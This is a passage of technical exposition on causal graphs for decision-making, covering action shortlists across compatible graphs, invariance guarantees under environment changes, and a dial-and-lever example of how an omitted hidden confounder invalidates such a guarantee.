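Actions need to be compared within one compatible graph at a time. In the graph A ∘–∘ Y ∘–∘ B, either A or B can influence Y, but not both, because A → Y ← B would imply different independences. Doing nothing can be the best choice in a compatible graph where A influences Y and shares a hidden cause with it. B has no effect on Y in that graph, so setting B gives the same reward as doing nothing. A shortlist that required an action to strictly beat every other action that matters in any compatible graph would therefore wrongly drop doing nothing.

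Park and Lee's 2026 paper also gives a counterexample to a graphical test they had proposed earlier for whether all the variables in a set can matter in the same compatible graph. Finding a direct test remains an open problem.

One compatible diagram is enough to keep an action on a shortlist, but invariance under a change is guaranteed only if the change passes the graph test in every compatible diagram. Suppose an agent sees B and sets C in the example above. A change in A's mechanism passes in every diagram, because the new policy removes A's influence on C. A change in B's mechanism passes only if B and Y share no hidden cause, which cannot be determined from the records. Recording another variable might settle the question. For example, a variable with an arrowhead into B and no edge to Y would make B → Y visible.

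### One missing two-headed arrow

Suppose the analyst draws a single diagram and leaves out a confounder. A machine has a dial C that shows 0 and 1 equally often. An agent reads the dial and sets a lever A. In past trials with random lever settings, the machine worked 90% of the time when the lever matched the dial and 10% when it didn't.

The analyst assumes that the dial controls the machine and draws

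C → A → Y and C → Y.

The analyst's diagram omits a hidden pressure that affects both the dial and the machine, so it is missing C ↔ Y. Someone then alters the dial. Knowing C blocks the path τ → C → Y, so the test applied to the analyst's diagram guarantees that matching the dial is still best. But in the correct diagram, knowing C also opens the path τ → C ↔ Y, so the test fails and gives no such guarantee.

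If the alteration makes the dial read backwards, matching it works only 10% of the time, while doing the opposite works 90%. More trials with the lever on the original machine couldn't have exposed the mistake, because both diagrams fit those results exactly. Turning the dial by hand would have exposed it, because matching the dial would still work 90% of the time if the dial controlled the machine, but only half the time if the hidden pressure did.

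A policy can still be good when the guarantee behind it is false. If the alteration reverses the dial only 30% of the time, matching the dial works 66% of the time and is still the best rule. The guarantee is false because it is meant to cover every possible alteration but fails for some.

Analysts can check how much a guarantee depends on missing arrows by adding each plausible two-headed arrow and repeating the test. Adding an arrow can open paths but never close them, so it can't turn a failure into a pass. The hidden cause that each new arrow represents may need selection nodes too.

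If the environments differ only in an earlier operator's habits, the guarantee holds whatever two-headed arrows the analyst adds. Other guarantees depend on those arrows. In the box game, the guarantee holds for every action when the box's starting location changes, but it would fail for the first action if a hidden cause linked that location to the first reward.
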